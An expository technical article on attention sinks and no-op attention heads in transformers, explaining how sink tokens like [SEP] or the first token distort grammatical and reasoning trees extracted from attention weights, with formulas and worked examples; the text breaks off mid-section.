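# Attention sinks and no-op attention when recovering trees from transformer attention

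## Attention, sinks and heads that do nothing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and components called attention heads carry information between them. For each token, a head computes weights that determine how much information that token receives from each of the others. Because each weight links a pair of tokens, researchers have used the weights as evidence of structure. They extract a tree from the weights and compare it with a correct one, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence or the steps by which a set of statements leads to an answer.

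But many heads put most of their weight on a token that has no place in either tree, such as the first token of the text, a separator or a comma. This is an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention from many other tokens, whatever its meaning. This definition depends only on where the weight goes, so a sink may still pass information on. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, uses a narrower definition that also requires a sink to carry little information.

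### What a head computes

Inside a layer, each token $i$ has a vector $x_i$. A head multiplies that vector by three matrices, learned in training, to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine how strongly $i$ attends to $j$. The value is what $j$ contributes when $i$ does attend to it. The head takes the dot product of query and key as a score, divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

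$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The weights form a table with one row for each attending token and one column for each token that receives attention. In BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes the whole text at once, the denominator sums over all tokens. GPT-style models predict text from left to right and apply a causal mask, so token $i$ attends only to itself and earlier tokens and gives every later token a weight of exactly 0.

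The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each scaled by its weight. An output matrix $W_O$ brings this sum back to the full length of $x_i$, and the layer adds the results of all its heads $h$ to the vector it started from:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i' = x_i + \sum_h o_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Every layer adds to this running vector, which is called the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) write out the same steps for the Llama models, which also rescale every vector to a common length before computing queries, keys and values.

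Token $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j W_O$ to token $i$, and its length depends as much on the length of the transformed value $v_j W_O$ as on the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. A weight of 0.9 on a transformed value of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.009, while a weight of 0.05 on one of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.1, about eleven times longer.

### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the attention weights in a row always sum to 1. Lowering every score in the row by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because the common factor cancels. A head therefore can't attend less overall, even when its query matches no key.

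An attention head can leave a token nearly unchanged only if the weighted sum of values is close to zero. It can do this easily by placing almost all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is called no-op attention, after the computing term for an instruction with no effect. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a clear case in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, one head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special token that many models place before the text. In the example they plot, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

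*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention has to work this way on one artificial task. Each sequence has a BOS token, one trigger token and otherwise random content. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of the tokens so far, excluding BOS, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer model leaves noticeable weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, its value matrix has to shrink their content to almost nothing. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it needs that content to compute the mean. The weight therefore has to go to BOS, whose content the task doesn't need, and it approaches 1 at every non-trigger position as the error goes to zero. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must show the pattern at some position. ReLU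 attention, which doesn't make rows sum to 1, solves the task exactly with no weight on BOS. How widely the theorem applies to real models depends on how many of their heads switch on and off like the apostrophe head.

### Separators and punctuation in BERT

The no-op idea is older than the proof. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, reached it by measuring how the 144 heads of BERT-base, twelve in each of twelve layers, distribute their attention. They ran the model on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. BERT's input format adds a [CLS] token at the start and a separator, [SEP], after each paragraph.

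In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. This token appears twice in a 128-token input, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were even. Early heads favoured [CLS], middle heads favoured [SEP], and deep heads favoured periods and commas. Clark and colleagues pointed out that [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and never masked out in training, and that periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". All of these tokens are therefore reliably available for a head to attend to.

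Heads processing [SEP] put more than 90% of their weight on that same token and on the other [SEP]. This is evidence against the rival explanation that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other heads to read, since [SEP] should then attend broadly over the segment to build the summary.

Specialised heads gave similar evidence. Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) links direct objects to their verbs, giving the verb more weight than any other word for 86.8% of direct objects. For words that aren't nouns, and so aren't direct objects, the head attends mostly to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attention to special tokens serves as a no-op when a head's function doesn't apply.

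They then checked how much the weight on [SEP] matters to the model's predictions. For each attention weight they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, its gradients become very small. This fits a no-op, because the derivative of the head's output with respect to $\alpha_{ij}$ in the formulas above is $v_j$, so a value vector near zero yields a gradient near zero. A small gradient is weaker evidence that the value vector is near zero, since a long vector in a direction that later layers don't use would give the same result. A gradient also describes only small changes, so it is a poor guide to the effect of removing half of a row.

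Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found the same columns, where nearly every token attends to the same one, in the attention maps of BERT models fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks. Almost all of the columns fell on [CLS] in earlier layers and [SEP] in later ones, although the researchers had expected some to fall on nouns, verbs or negations. They also trained a classifier to sort the maps by shape. Depending on the task, between 32% and 61% of the maps had an irregular pattern that could reflect linguistic structure. The rest showed columns, diagonals along neighbouring words, or blocks within a sentence.

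### The first token in GPT-style models

In GPT-style models, which have no [SEP], the weight falls mostly on the first token. Barbero and colleagues trace the name "attention sink" to work by Xiao and colleagues on these models, and note that Vig and Belinkov had already described the pattern in 2019, calling it "null attention".

The sink share, $\lambda$, is the part of one row's attention that falls on sink tokens. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first position received 56.3% of attention on average, over layers 4 to 11 and the later half of 40-token inputs. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 46.7% across the layers of a model they trained, and 83% in its layer 21. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found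 the most recent and highest average, 59.8%, across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels, but used a looser definition of sinks that included the BOS token, the first 64 positions, newlines and any token with more than 5% of the attention in the passage.

The average share varied widely between layers in Oskin's census. It was 84% in layer 2 but between 35% and 39% in layers 0 and 13. The median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for only 3.8% of tokens, so a typical row splits its weight between sinks and ordinary tokens, and heads that are plainly off are the exception. Oskin also spread the sink weight of whole heads evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers tested, this damaged the model more than switching the head off, as one would expect if the sink's value is harmless and the values of ordinary tokens are not.

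Whether the first token becomes a sink because of its position or because of the token itself seems to depend on training. In GPT-2, the cause is position. When Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the first token's embedding, its share of attention stayed at 0.561, but when they replaced its position signal with the second position's, the share fell to 0.017. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a BOS token always in first place, and these models relied on the token itself. Without it, the proportion of heads with a sink on the first token dropped from 91% to almost nothing, and prediction became far worse.

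The leading explanations of the first-token sink mostly answer different questions, so they can all be true. The softmax constraint explains why spare attention weight has to collect somewhere. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose rows need not sum to 1, and no sinks formed. Protection against over-mixing would explain why idle heads are useful. Attention averages token vectors, and repeated averaging over many layers and long texts makes them hard to tell apart. Putting weight on a sink slows this down. When Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much more strongly to other tokens if they had first removed BOS. Massive activations explain how the first token attracts the weight. In an early layer, a few coordinates of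 its vector become extremely large, and normalization then makes the vector nearly the same in every text, so queries can learn to align with it. Gu and colleagues found this alignment in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's key and value both have small norms but the key points in almost the same direction as the queries. Massive activations can produce a sink but aren't required, since the sinks remained when Sun and colleagues suppressed the activations by changing the normalization.

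Newer designs give heads another way to output almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that can scale a head's output towards zero, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses such a gate, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 does too. A learned extra slot that absorbs spare weight reduces attention to the first token less thoroughly. In the tests described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the slot replaced the first token as the main sink in only some heads. Anyone reading attention weights therefore has to measure the sink in the particular model they are studying.

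### What this means for structure recovery

Structure recovery means extracting a tree or graph from a model's attention and comparing it with the correct one. Clark and colleagues did this for grammar. For each word, they predicted that it depends on the other word with the most attention weight. No single head recovered whole sentences well. The best head got 34.5% of words right, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. A small trained classifier that combined all the heads with information about the words reached 77%. The same approach extends to a reasoning tree, whose nodes are the statements needed for an answer and whose levels are the steps that combine them.

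All such methods treat $\alpha_{ij}$ as the strength of a link between two tokens, but token $j$'s actual contribution to token $i$ is $\alpha_{ij} v_j W_O$. In no-op attention, the token with the largest weight in the row contributes almost nothing. An extraction that keeps the sink will attach many tokens to it, turning the tree into a star around [SEP] or the first token. Dropping the sink leaves weights that sum to $1 - \lambda$. If the sink's share $\lambda$ is 0.95, the other tokens divide 0.05 between them, and tiny differences among their weights determine the edge. These differences may be meaningless, because the head's function often doesn't apply in such a row. For example, when head 8-10 processes an adverb and puts nearly all its attention on [SEP], the second-largest weight doesn't reflect a learned link from the adverb to its verb.

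## How a tree is extracted from attention weights

BERT-base produces 144 tables of attention weights for a sentence, one for each head, while a tree over the sentence's $n$ words has only $n-1$ edges. To get a tree from these tables, researchers choose which layers and heads to read, merge tokens into words or longer units, and in some studies average the heads together. They then apply a rule that turns weights into edges, and compare those edges with the correct tree.

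### Choosing heads and merging tokens

Researchers studying grammar usually extract a tree from each head separately and report the best result, which keeps specialised heads visible. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did this for the 384 heads of BERT-large. But the best of 384 scores on one set of sentences is partly luck, so the same head would probably do somewhat worse on new sentences.

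Li, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, chose heads without looking at the correct trees. Their trees link each clause or short utterance in a dialogue to an earlier one that it responds to. For each head, they averaged the attention weights on the links of its own tree, and they used the head with the highest average. This favours heads with sharply concentrated attention, whether or not it falls on the right links. Their best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) with this method was 57.2, which they got only after fine-tuning the model to put shuffled utterances back in order. Attaching every utterance to the one before it scores 56.8. Using a few dozen annotated dialogues to choose the head raised their score to 59.3.

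The nodes of a grammatical tree are whole words, but a model's tokens are often pieces of words. Clark and colleagues sum the attention that goes to the pieces of a word and average the attention that comes from them. For words $a$ and $b$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$, the merged weight is

$$\bar\alpha_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b}\alpha_{ij}$$

and each row still sums to 1. For longer units, researchers tend to average over both sets of tokens. Li and colleagues did this for utterances, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) does it for the sentences of a model's written reasoning. Averaging keeps a long sentence from collecting more weight merely because it has more tokens, but the merged rows no longer sum to 1.

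### Rules that turn weights into edges

The simplest rule makes the most-attended other word the parent:

$$\text{parent}(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}$$

Clark and colleagues used this rule to find specialised heads, such as head 8-10 for direct objects. Because the rule handles each word separately, it can match two words to each other in a bidirectional model, and the edges may not form a tree.

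Suppose a head in such a model gives these weights for the sentence "dogs chase small cats", with special tokens left out. Each row shows how one word's attention is divided.

| | dogs | chase | small | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **chase** | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **small** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **cats** | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The correct tree links "dogs" and "cats" to the verb "chase", and "small" to "cats". Under the most-attended rule, "dogs" is linked to "chase" because each attends most to the other, and "small" is linked to "cats" for the same reason. This leaves two separate pairs, with no link between "chase" and its object "cats", although the attention weight between them is 0.40 in both directions.

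A maximum spanning tree can't split into disconnected pieces this way, because it is the tree with the largest total weight among those that connect all the words. Raganato and Tiedemann extracted such trees from translation models in 2018, and Htut and colleagues did the same with BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Both studies treat the table as a graph with an arrow from each attending word to every word it attends to, and run the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm on it. Starting from a given root, the algorithm picks the heaviest arrow into every word except the root. If some of these arrows form a loop, it merges the loop into a single node, adjusts the weights of the arrows into that node and repeats the selection. Once no loops remain, it unpacks the merged nodes and drops one arrow from each loop. Both studies took the root from the correct tree, which Htut and colleagues acknowledge may raise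 the scores slightly.

Heads also differ in the direction of their attention. One head may link a verb and its object by having the object attend to the verb, and another by the reverse. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, multiply the two weights for each pair before they compute the spanning tree:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ji}$$

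The symmetrized product multiplies each entry of the table by the matching entry of its transpose, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped. In the example, the product is 0.315 for "dogs" and "chase", 0.315 for "small" and "cats", and 0.16 for "chase" and "cats". Every other pair is below 0.01, so the spanning tree is correct. The product is high only when both words attend to each other, so it can miss a link where only one attends to the other. This could matter in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that in the best head for nearly every relation, the dependent word attends to its parent and not the reverse.

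A probe is a small classifier that predicts the tree from the weights, and it can use all the heads at once. Clark and colleagues gave each head $h$ two coefficients, $w_h$ and $u_h$, one for each direction of attention. The probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ is then

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_h w_h\,\alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + u_h\,\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\Big)$$

Training on annotated sentences sets the coefficients. In a second version, the coefficients depend on the two words, so the head that best links articles to their nouns can count most when the word is "the". A nearest-neighbour probe stores labelled examples and gives a new case the most common label among the stored examples most similar to it, so it has no coefficients to train.

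Unlike a single-head method, a probe can combine heads that each track a single relation. But a trained probe may also learn part of the task from its labels, so its score needs to be compared with a control. In *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extract trees without training a network, by estimating mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They have tested the method on several open-source language models.

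### What changes in a causal model

Because of the causal mask in GPT-style models, each token after the first must have an earlier token as its parent. Following the parents therefore always leads back to the first token, so the most-attended rule always yields a tree rooted there. This is already the maximum spanning tree for that root, since every token gets its heaviest link and these links never form a loop.

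Many correct trees cannot be recovered from a causal model's attention, because each word can attach to only one earlier word. In "dogs chase small cats", the only correct edge for "small" connects it to "cats", which comes later, so "small" has to attach wrongly to "dogs" or "chase". "Cats" has correct edges to both "chase" and "small", but can take only one of them as its parent. At most two of the three edges can be right, however well the head tracks grammar.

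The symmetrized product cannot distinguish between spanning trees under a causal mask, because the mask sets either $\alpha_{ij}$ or $\alpha_{ji}$ to 0 for any two different tokens, which makes their product 0. Adding the two weights instead would keep the unmasked one.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted the most-attended rule to two families of causal models, GPT-2 and Pythia. For each word, they take the largest attention weight to or from it, so "small" can attach to "cats" because "cats" attends to "small". This makes loops possible again, and the weights in the two directions are on different scales. The tenth token in a text spreads its attention over ten tokens, so its weights average 0.1. Later tokens in a 1,024-token context spread theirs over hundreds, so their weights to the tenth token average about 0.002. Aoyama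 and Wilcox found that correcting for this difference in scale had little effect on their results.

### Scoring the tree

The usual score for an extracted tree is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of correct edges recovered, ignoring direction. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) defines it over a whole data set as

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{\sum_s |E_s \cap \hat{E}_s|}{\sum_s |E_s|}$$

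where $E_s$ is the set of edges in the correct tree for sentence $s$ and $\hat{E}_s$ is the set of extracted edges. Every edge counts once, so short sentences don't dominate. If a method recovers all 3 edges of one sentence and 9 of the 27 edges of another, its UUAS is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages would give 67%.

In the four-word example, the most-attended rule recovers two of the three edges and the symmetrized spanning tree recovers all three. But linking every word to the next one also recovers two. Grammatical relations often join neighbouring words, so a UUAS means little without such a baseline. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is stricter. It counts a word as correct only if the method also gets the direction of the edge right, so the two scores aren't comparable.

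### How well attention recovers grammar

The best single head in BERT-base scored only about 8 UAS points above the next-word baseline. Htut and colleagues report that the best trees Raganato and Tiedemann extracted from translation models weren't significantly better than that type of baseline. The spanning trees that Htut and colleagues extracted from BERT-large and RoBERTa beat it in most layers, but only slightly, even when they supplied the correct root.

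Heads do much better on single relations. In BERT-large, the best head for direct objects linked 86.4% of them correctly, ignoring direction, while a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance got 40.5%. For subjects, the figures were 60.7% and 40.4%. The gap was smaller for adjectives (84.0% versus 78.7%) because an adjective's noun is usually in a predictable place. Htut and colleagues concluded that some BERT heads specialize in individual relations, but no single head parses whole sentences.

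Ravishankar and colleagues tested mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on 18 languages. The best head's UUAS ranged from 41 to 64, depending on the language, compared with 36 to 55 for a baseline that links neighbouring words. The best head beat the baseline in every language, by 13 points in Czech and 11 in English but by only 1 point in French, Italian and Chinese. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to parse, the best head's score rose from 47 to 71 in English and from 53 to 78 in Czech. These scores come from the sentences used for fine-tuning, so they show that a single head can hold most of a tree, but not that it would do so on new text.

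Newer models of the same type score about as well. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) also built trees from attention. They got a UUAS of 45.1 for BERT-base and between 45.5 and 51.8 for eight small models they trained themselves.

Combining heads helps more. Clark and colleagues trained a supervised probe on the attention from 144 heads, which reached a UAS of 77 with information about the words and 61 without it. A classifier that used word vectors and the distance between words, but no attention, scored 58. The probe with word information fell to 30 when it was given attention from a BERT whose weights were random apart from the pretrained embeddings, so most of its accuracy depends on what BERT learned in training. However, its score reflects all the heads and the classifier together, and the tree can't be read off any one attention table.

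In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B with a UAS-style score adapted to the causal mask. They looked for heads that follow single grammatical relations and heads that follow paths of two or three, such as from a verb through a noun to the noun's preposition. Some heads matched both, and others seemed to specialise in one. A strong link between two words may therefore reflect a real grammatical path and still count as an error in UUAS, which only credits single edges of the correct tree.

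A higher recovery score also doesn't imply that a model handles grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares the UAS and UUAS of three syntax probes on 32 models with the models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair. It finds no statistically significant relationship across the full data set.

### MechanisticProbe: from grammar to reasoning

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, applied structure recovery to reasoning trees. Their method, MechanisticProbe, reads the attention of a causal model as it answers a question from a list of statements. It then predicts which statements the answer needs and at which step each one comes in. They used three tasks:

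- **The k-th smallest element.** GPT-2 sees 16 numbers in random order, each a single token, and must output the $k$-th smallest. The leaves of the tree are the $k$ smallest numbers, and the root is the $k$-th smallest. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each $k$ from 1 to 8.
- **ProofWriter.** The model gets facts and rules in plain English and must decide whether a further statement is true.
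- **The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).** These are multiple-choice questions from school science exams, about 1,000 of which have annotated reasoning trees.

The experiments on ProofWriter and ARC used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with four solved examples in the prompt. The ProofWriter experiments also used a fine-tuned version. They included only trees of depth 0 or 1, because deeper problems can have several valid trees. Suppose Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. To conclude that Erin is white, a model could first infer that Erin is rough or first combine the two rules, but the annotation contains only one of these orders.

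#### Reducing the attention

A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads produces $L \times H \times |T|^2$ weights for a text of $|T|$ tokens, which for LLaMA means about ten million weights for a 100-token prompt. Hou and colleagues keep only the row of the last token, because the model predicts the answer from that token's final vector. They then average over the heads, which leaves one number for each token $j$ in each layer $l$:

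$$a^{(l)}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{|T|,\,j}$$

They don't multiply the attention tables of successive layers to trace information through the model, because in a causal model the product puts nearly all the weight on the first token as layers are added. If every token gives the first token a weight of at least $\epsilon$ in every layer, the first token's share of the accumulated attention after $L$ layers is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^L$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 32 layers, this minimum is about 97%.

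For LLaMA they merge the tokens of each statement $S_i$ and use all the tokens of the question $Q$ in place of the last token. Here the paper contradicts itself. In the notation used above, its formula is

$$A^{(l,h)}_i = \max_{t \in Q}\; \max_{s \in S_i}\; \alpha^{(l,h)}_{ts}$$

which takes a maximum over the statement's tokens as well as the question's. The text says that they took the mean over the statement's tokens, because a maximum can't distinguish statements that share many words. A figure caption also says mean, so that is probably what they did. The difference can be large. In a ten-token statement with one weight of 0.20 and nine of 0.01, the maximum is 0.20 and the mean is 0.029.

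Finally, they drop layers whose attention can be removed from LLaMA with little loss of accuracy. With the four-example prompt, this removes 13 of the 32 layers for ProofWriter and 15 for ARC. For the fine-tuned model, it removes 18.

#### Two predictions and two scores

Let $A$ be the reduced attention, $G$ the reasoning tree and $V$ the set of statements in it. MechanisticProbe splits the problem in two:

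$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A)\; P(G \mid V, A)$$

One nearest-neighbour classifier predicts whether each statement belongs in the tree. A second predicts the height of each statement that belongs. In these tasks, a tree can have several leaves but only one node at each height above them, so the heights determine the tree.

Hou and colleagues measure each classifier by its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores over the classes. They rescale the result against the same classifier's F1 on $A_{\text{rand}}$, the attention of a randomly initialized model:

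$$S_{P1} = \frac{F_1(V \mid A) - F_1(V \mid A_{\text{rand}})}{1 - F_1(V \mid A_{\text{rand}})}, \qquad S_{P2} = \frac{F_1(G \mid V, A) - F_1(G \mid V, A_{\text{rand}})}{1 - F_1(G \mid V, A_{\text{rand}})}$$

A score of 0 means the model's attention is no more informative than the random model's, and 1 means perfect prediction. For example, for the second-smallest number, the fine-tuned GPT-2 gave an $F_1$ of 0.968 for choosing the numbers and the random model gave 0.486, so $S_{P1}$ is $0.482/0.514$, or about 94%.

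#### Results for GPT-2 and LLaMA

The fine-tuned GPT-2 models answered between 91% and 99.6% of the number problems correctly. Their $S_{P1}$ was 93% for $k=1$ and 79% for $k=8$, and their $S_{P2}$ stayed between 88% and 98%. GPT-2 without fine-tuning solved none of the problems, and its scores never exceeded 26% for $S_{P1}$ and 21% for $S_{P2}$. However, $S_{P2}$ is an easy test here. The root of the tree is the number the model is about to output, so a head that attends to the answer to copy it would be enough to reveal the root.

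The results on ProofWriter depend heavily on how many statements the prompt contains. The table gives percentages for problems of depth 1, all of which the fine-tuned model answered correctly.

| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | $S_{P1}$, four examples | $S_{P2}$, four examples | $S_{P1}$, fine-tuned | $S_{P2}$, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
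| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 | 40.1 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 77.6 | 32.7 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 | 21.1 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 80.0 | 15.8 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 |

With 24 statements, the reduced attention reveals little about which ones LLaMA needs, even though the model usually answers correctly. The high $S_{P2}$ doesn't make up for this, because the height classifier is given the useful statements. A classifier could also predict heights well just by telling facts from rules if most trees look like the paper's example about Erin, where the fact is at the bottom and the rules are above it.

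The pattern is reversed on ARC, where $S_{P1}$ was 97% for trees of depth 1 and 96% for depth 2, while $S_{P2}$ was 62% and 53%. LLaMA answered only about 55% of these questions correctly, so attention can single out the right statements even in a model that often answers incorrectly.

Hou and colleagues also drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter examples. Across the samples, accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with $S_{P2}$ but only 0.27 with $S_{P1}$. Harder examples could lower both accuracy and $S_{P2}$, so the correlation doesn't establish that LLaMA uses the tree. They tested that question separately by pruning heads from GPT-2.

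#### Layers, heads and later work

When Hou and colleagues added layers one at a time, the two scores rose at different depths. In GPT-2, $S_{P1}$ was high after the first few layers, but $S_{P2}$ wasn't high until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA, $S_{P1}$ levelled off by layer 2 and $S_{P2}$ in the middle layers. Hou and colleagues concluded that the models first find the useful statements and then work out the steps.

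*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a broadly similar order in five newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and phi-4. Early heads seem to gather the relevant facts, and heads in the middle layers check whether a rule's conditions hold. A small number of heads account for much of the effect on which rule the model selects. Averaging over all heads, as MechanisticProbe does, could hide such heads. If one of the 32 heads in a LLaMA layer gives a statement a weight of 0.80 and the other 31 each give it 0.02, the average is 0.044. Hou and colleagues list this averaging as a limitation of their method.

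The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites MechanisticProbe as evidence that language models carry out multi-step reasoning internally. MechanisticProbe's scores support a narrower claim, that attention contains information about trees with one or two steps. On ProofWriter, attention contains little of this information when the prompt is long.

MechanisticProbe also works only when the answer is a single token. For models that write out their reasoning, *ATTNPO* (2026) scores each step by the average attention its tokens receive from the final answer, computed separately for each head. *Thought Anchors* scores each sentence by the attention it receives from sentences at least four places later. Both methods rank steps by importance but don't extract a tree. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) recovers a full graph for ProofWriter and other tasks, but from hidden states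 instead of attention. Its probes predict each statement's depth, the distance between statements, and which statements depend directly on each other. These predictions determine the edges.

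## How attention on sink tokens changes the extracted tree

A small example with invented numbers shows what a sink can do to a tree. A causal model reads a BOS token followed by four items, S1 to S4, which could be words or statements. In the correct tree, S1 is the root, S2 and S3 depend on S1, and S4 depends on S2. One attention head, head A, gives these weights:

| | BOS | S1 | S2 | S3 | Correct parent |
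|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S2** | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | S1 |
| **S3** | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | S1 |
| **S4** | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | S2 |

The blank cells are 0 because the causal mask blocks attention to later items and each item's weight on itself is negligible here. In every row, the correct parent gets more weight than any other item, but BOS gets far more than the parent.

### A star around the sink

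The most-attended rule attaches S2, S3 and S4 to BOS. This produces a star centred on BOS with none of the three correct edges, so its UUAS is 0. The maximum spanning tree rooted at BOS is the same star.

A sink can do this with a much smaller share than 0.90. Suppose a row gives the sink a share $\lambda$, and the correct parent gets a fraction $r$ of what remains. The parent's weight is then $r(1-\lambda)$, so the sink beats it when

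$$\lambda > \frac{r}{1+r}$$

When the sink's share of attention exceeds 0.5, the sink receives more than the parent, even if the parent gets all the remaining attention ($r=1$). S4 gives S2 60% of the remainder, so BOS would receive more attention than S2 in that row with any share above 0.375. In GPT-2, the first position's average share of 56.3% is above both thresholds.

Under the causal mask, every later token can attend to the first token, which makes it the natural centre of a star in the extracted tree. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the mask as a graph and describes the first token as its centre node for this reason. A star around the first token is therefore not evidence that the other items depend on it.

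Keeping several of the most-attended tokens in each row, instead of just one, doesn't avoid the sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) took the $N$ tokens with the most weight in each head and multiplied their value vectors by their weights. They scored how well these vectors separate from those of the other tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Including the sink roughly halved the score across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score fell from about 0.6 to 0.15 at $N=16$. The score measures geometry, and the researchers had no correct trees to compare with, but they warn against treating the top attention weights as a uniform signal of relevance.

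Sinks may also help explain why attention did poorly in a study of reasoning. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model gives the same answer when it sees only the tokens that a method marks as important. On two sets of maths word problems, tokens chosen by attention did about as badly as tokens chosen at random. They suggest that attention mainly captures surface correlations, but they didn't test whether sinks were the cause.

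### Idle heads in an average

Averaging the heads of a layer can produce a wrong edge even when nobody counts BOS as a possible parent. Take the row for S4 in a layer with twelve heads, as in GPT-2. One head has the correct link, and the other eleven are idle:

| | BOS | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The active head** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **Each of 11 idle heads** | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
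| **Average of all 12** | 0.833 | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.082 |

BOS has the largest average, as expected. Among the items, S3 now has a larger average than S2, the correct parent. Each idle head gives the items 0.10, but eleven of them give 1.10 in total, more than the 0.90 from the active head.

The error arises because the idle heads all skew their remaining attention towards the most recent item. If each idle head spread its remaining 0.10 evenly, S2 would still have the highest average, at 0.081 against 0.039 for S3. But the gap between them would be only 0.042, compared with 0.50 in the active head, so a slight bias shared by the idle heads could reverse it. Excluding idle heads from the average would prevent the error, provided that researchers can identify them.

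### Sink shares that differ between rows

The weight that row $i$ gives to an ordinary token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)\,r_{ij}$$

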